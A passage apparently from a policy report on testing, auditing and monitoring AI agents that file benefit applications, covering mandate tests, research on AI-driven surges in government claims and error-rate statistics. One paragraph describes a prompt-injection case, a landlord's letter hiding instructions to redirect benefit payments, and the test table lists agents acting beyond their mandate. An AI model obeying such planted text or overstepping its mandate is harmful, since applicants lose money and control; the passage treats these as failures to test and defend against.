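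### Turning supervision into tests

Propel's principles and the idea of a digital mandate suggest five requirements that testers could check before an agent is released. The test environment would need an online account, a caseworker and an applicant who can change her mind.

| Requirement | What the testers do | The agent fails if |
|---|---|---|
| It identifies itself | Give it one form with a box for helpers and one without, then have a caseworker write to it | It passes itself off as the applicant |
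| It stays within its mandate | Let it renew SNAP, then put a Medicaid renewal and a request for new bank details in the same account | It acts on either without asking |
| It never signs unseen text | Change the declaration after the applicant has read it | It ticks the box without showing her the new text |
| It keeps a readable log | Give the log to an adviser who doesn't know the case | The adviser can't tell where an entry came from or who approved it |
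| The applicant can revoke its access | Withdraw permission during an upload, a week before a renewal is due | It acts again, or doesn't tell her about the renewal |

The log could protect the mother if an agency accused her of hiding her brother, because it would show whether the agent had asked about him. It should also list the boxes the agent left empty, with the reason for each. The log would contain private details, so the applicant should decide who sees it.

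Revoking an agent's access can be difficult because the agent may have saved a password or scheduled a task for next month. The applicant may also have relied on it to watch for letters, so the agent should hand over a list of open deadlines when it stops.

Testing the agent alone is not enough to ensure that it stays within its mandate, because an attacker could hijack an agent that normally behaves well. A landlord's letter, for example, might contain hidden instructions to change the account that receives benefit payments. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, proposes that the service itself check every important request. The service would verify who runs the agent and whether the person's permission covers the action, then apply its own limits, such as asking the person to confirm anything irreversible. The person would get a receipt for each completed action and could challenge what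 was done. Testers could deliberately make an agent exceed its mandate to see whether the service blocks it.

These checks assume that the agent identifies itself. Loosemore warns that an agent working in a person's own browser may be indistinguishable from that person. Developers will also have little reason to declare their agents if agencies respond by blocking them or delaying the claims. Propel leaves open whether agencies should treat AI-assisted cases the same as those in which a human helped. If they don't, people whose agents identify themselves could get the worst service. The safest approach is to ask every applicant to confirm irreversible steps, whether or not an agent appears to be involved.

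### What tests of single cases miss

An agent could pass all five tests and still cause trouble if a million people used it in the same month. Suppose a benefits office can decide 1,000 applications a week and agents raise the number it receives to 1,200. After ten weeks, 2,000 applications are waiting, and new applicants wait about two weeks longer, even if they don't use an agent and every form is correct.

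Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for signs that such surges have begun. They used language models to search for cases in 12 countries and identified 2,288 services to investigate. They included a case only if there was a plausible way for AI to make submissions easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement from an official or a reputable outside source that AI was involved. They found 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions, nine of them in benefits and social protection.

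In Germany, some social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blamed AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. Of the 84 cases, 90% involved longer or more complicated submissions, 60% involved a rise in the number of submissions, and half involved both.

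Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused these surges. Only 25 cases have figures on volume over time, and some of the plotted increases began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Changes in policy or the economy can also raise demand. The search collected only positive cases, so it can't show what share of services had a surge. The researchers argue that any other explanation would require many independent sources to be wrong about AI. But the sources may not be independent, because officials read the same news, and an agency with a backlog may find it convenient to blame AI.

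The cases also provide little evidence about agents that take actions. The researchers' definition of "agent" includes chatbots that can search the web. In 87% of cases, the apparent cause was text that language models had generated cheaply. People generally handled the rest of the procedure themselves, and the researchers saw no clear signs yet of agents navigating official websites. Officials could have overlooked some agents, though, because short form entries are harder to recognise as AI-generated than longer text.

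Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest near-term risk in services that offer a lot of money but have been hard to use, such as tax refunds and court claims. AI removes the difficulty that has kept many people from using them. A limit such as one tax return per person per year reduces the risk. By the same reasoning, SNAP is moderately exposed. Its form is long and the office must decide within 30 days, but a household can't collect the benefit twice.

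Higher demand can mean that a programme is doing its job better, as when 200 more families a week claim food assistance they qualify for. But some governments set benefit budgets on the assumption that many eligible people won't claim. Schmitz and colleagues point out that a government that cannot afford full take-up may cut payments or narrow eligibility. Accurate agents could therefore leave existing claimants with less.

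Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the cases, usually on a small scale. They added obstacles in 14 cases, introduced AI tools in 21 and made small changes to the service in 13. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation.

Fees and similar obstacles work quickly but can exclude the wrong people. A $30 fee matters little to a company that takes a share of large court awards, but it is more than half of the $50 a month that the mother loses. Many jurisdictions forbid fees for welfare applications, but an agency could still close its online form or require an in-person visit, which is hard for someone with small children or a disability. Some obstacles may hardly affect agents, such as CAPTCHAs, which still slow people down but no longer reliably keep software out.

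Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments check which services are exposed, add digital identity to those most at risk, and clarify which responses are legal. With digital identity, an agency could limit submissions per person without charging anyone, and fill in facts it already has. But some people can't get or use a digital identity, so the agency would still need another route for them.

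Testers could look for this problem by having an agent act for 10,000 invented households in a simulation where the office has limited staff. They could then count duplicate claims, hopeless appeals and unnecessary pages. They should also measure how long households without an agent wait, because an agent that appeals every decision might help its own users a little while making everyone else wait much longer.

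### Monitoring after release

Once people are using an agent, agencies can compare its cases with others if the files record which cases involved one. The form on which SNAP auditors record their findings, the Food and Nutrition Service's *Quality Control Review Schedule* (2016), already has a field for whether the household used an authorised representative when it applied. A similar field for agents would let agencies use the official audits to compare error rates.

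Refusals, corrections and appeals can be signs of different problems. A rise in refusals for missing documents or missed interviews suggests that the agent is failing at the procedure. Frequent corrections by caseworkers suggest that it is entering wrong information. Successful appeals can be a sign of misunderstandings of the rules, but few appeals may mean only that people did not notice mistakes.

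A simple comparison can mislead if agents attract different kinds of cases. In the invented example below, the agent does worse in both groups but appears to do better overall, because most of its users have simple cases.

| Cases | With an agent: refused | Without an agent: refused |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 40 of 800 (5%) | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| Complicated | 60 of 200 (30%) | 175 of 700 (25%) |
| All | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 187 of 1,000 (18.7%) |

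Agencies should compare error rates in applications prepared with and without agents among similar households, taking account of wages, children, language and whether the claim is new. Undeclared agents also distort the results because their applications are counted in the comparison group. If 4% of applications prepared by agents and 2% of those prepared without them contained a serious error, the true gap would be 2 percentage points. But if undeclared agents prepared 30% of the comparison group's applications, that group's error rate would be 2.6% and the gap would appear to be 1.4 points.

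Audits are still necessary because when an agent claims too little, there may be no refusal, correction or appeal to reveal the error. Auditors should review a random sample of agent-assisted cases, as reviewers do for SNAP's official error rate, but unlike that rate, the audit should count small monthly losses. Auditors also need to be independent, so a developer should not be the only auditor of its own agent. SNAP's federal regulations (eCFR) generally bar local office staff from carrying out its quality reviews, so that reviewers have no prior knowledge of the case.

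Auditors would need about 1,140 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 4%. A state's official SNAP audits cover only about 1,000 cases a year on average, and agents would have prepared only some of them. A single state's ordinary audits would probably miss the difference, so states would have to pool their results or review extra cases.

Developers should also retest whenever the rules change, for example if USDA ends broad-based categorical eligibility. Testers can prepare pairs of cases with the same facts and different dates, one just before the change and one just after. The agent should apply the old rule to the first case and the new rule to the second, and should not apply a rule that the government has only proposed. Developers should retest after updates to the model or the agency's website too, and running a small set of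 cases every week could catch unannounced changes.

Monitoring does little good if nobody can act on the results. In 2015, the federal government knew about Benefit Assist's problems but had to rely on Intuit's cooperation. With a system of mandates like the one Estonia plans, an authority could suspend a faulty agent's access while still letting people apply themselves. The authority would need to warn users immediately, since some would be relying on the agent to meet a deadline that week.

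Correcting the agent protects only future applicants. If an audit found that the agent had stopped asking about childcare, the developer should search its logs for every household the agent failed to ask and notify those households. SNAP's rules on restoring lost benefits generally cover losses that the agency caused, so a family may never recover what it lost because its own agent failed to ask.
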